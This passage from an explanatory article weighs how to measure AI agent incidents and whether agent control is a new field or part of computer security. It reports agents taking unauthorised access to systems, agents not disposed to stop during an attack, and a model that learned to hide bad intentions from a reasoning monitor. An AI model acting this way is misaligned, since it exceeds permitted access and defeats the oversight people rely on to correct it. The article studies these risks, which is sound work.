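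Most of the available numbers come from surveys. In the briefing that Koyejo's lab contributed to, 80% of organisations reported risky behaviour by agents, such as unauthorised access to systems. That figure doesn't separate trivial events from serious ones, and it can't show whether the other 20% had better safeguards or poorer monitoring.

A proper comparison would need many companies. Suppose 10% of companies have a serious agent incident each year and a good framework halves this to 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

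n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

companies, where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. With 0.10 and 0.05, n is about 430. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, it is about 4,700. Assignment is a further difficulty, because companies that choose a strict framework are probably more careful in other ways, so a study that merely observed them would exaggerate the framework's benefit.

The October practices define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near misses are more common than serious incidents, so if companies reported them consistently, researchers could compare safeguards with fewer participants. But careful companies notice more near misses, so the comparison would also have to account for how closely each company was looking.

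### A new field, or part of an old one?

Most of NIST's commenters would make this work a branch of computer security. Security engineers already know how to isolate programs, limit credentials, disclose flaws and respond to break-ins, and most of the proposals above extend their current work. A separate field might waste years rediscovering what they already know. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents academic computer scientists, asked for closer ties between researchers and working security staff, and a new discipline could easily weaken those ties.

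Alignment researchers, who study how to make models pursue the goals people intend, can reply that security controls depend on the model more than they seem to. Hayum and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor caught bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but learned to hide its intentions. Training can therefore cause a monitor outside the model to fail. Alignment researchers can also point to the attack on Hugging Face, where most of the agents were not disposed to stop.

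The case for a new field rests on the work that neither group treats as its own. For example, when a benefits agent misreads incomes, there is no attacker and the agent has no hidden goals. The work draws on statistics to choose which configurations to test, psychology to address approval by habit, and law and management to decide whether to deploy. Aviation and medicine have safety specialists who combine such skills and learn from accidents across their industries. But founding a field does not guarantee progress. Hayum and colleagues quote Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers who broke the twelve defences, as saying that his own field wrote over 9,000 papers on attacks against machine learning in ten years and "got nowhere".

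Enforcement, identity and the disclosure of flaws fit best within computer security, and the model's dispositions within alignment research. No existing field clearly covers incident statistics, the sampling of configurations or the decision to deploy. How much these need a field of their own depends on whether testing a few dozen configurations can predict how the rest will behave, and nobody has run that experiment. If it can, existing testing bodies could do the work as a routine service. Otherwise, every high-risk deployment will need its own investigation, and somebody will have to train the investigators.
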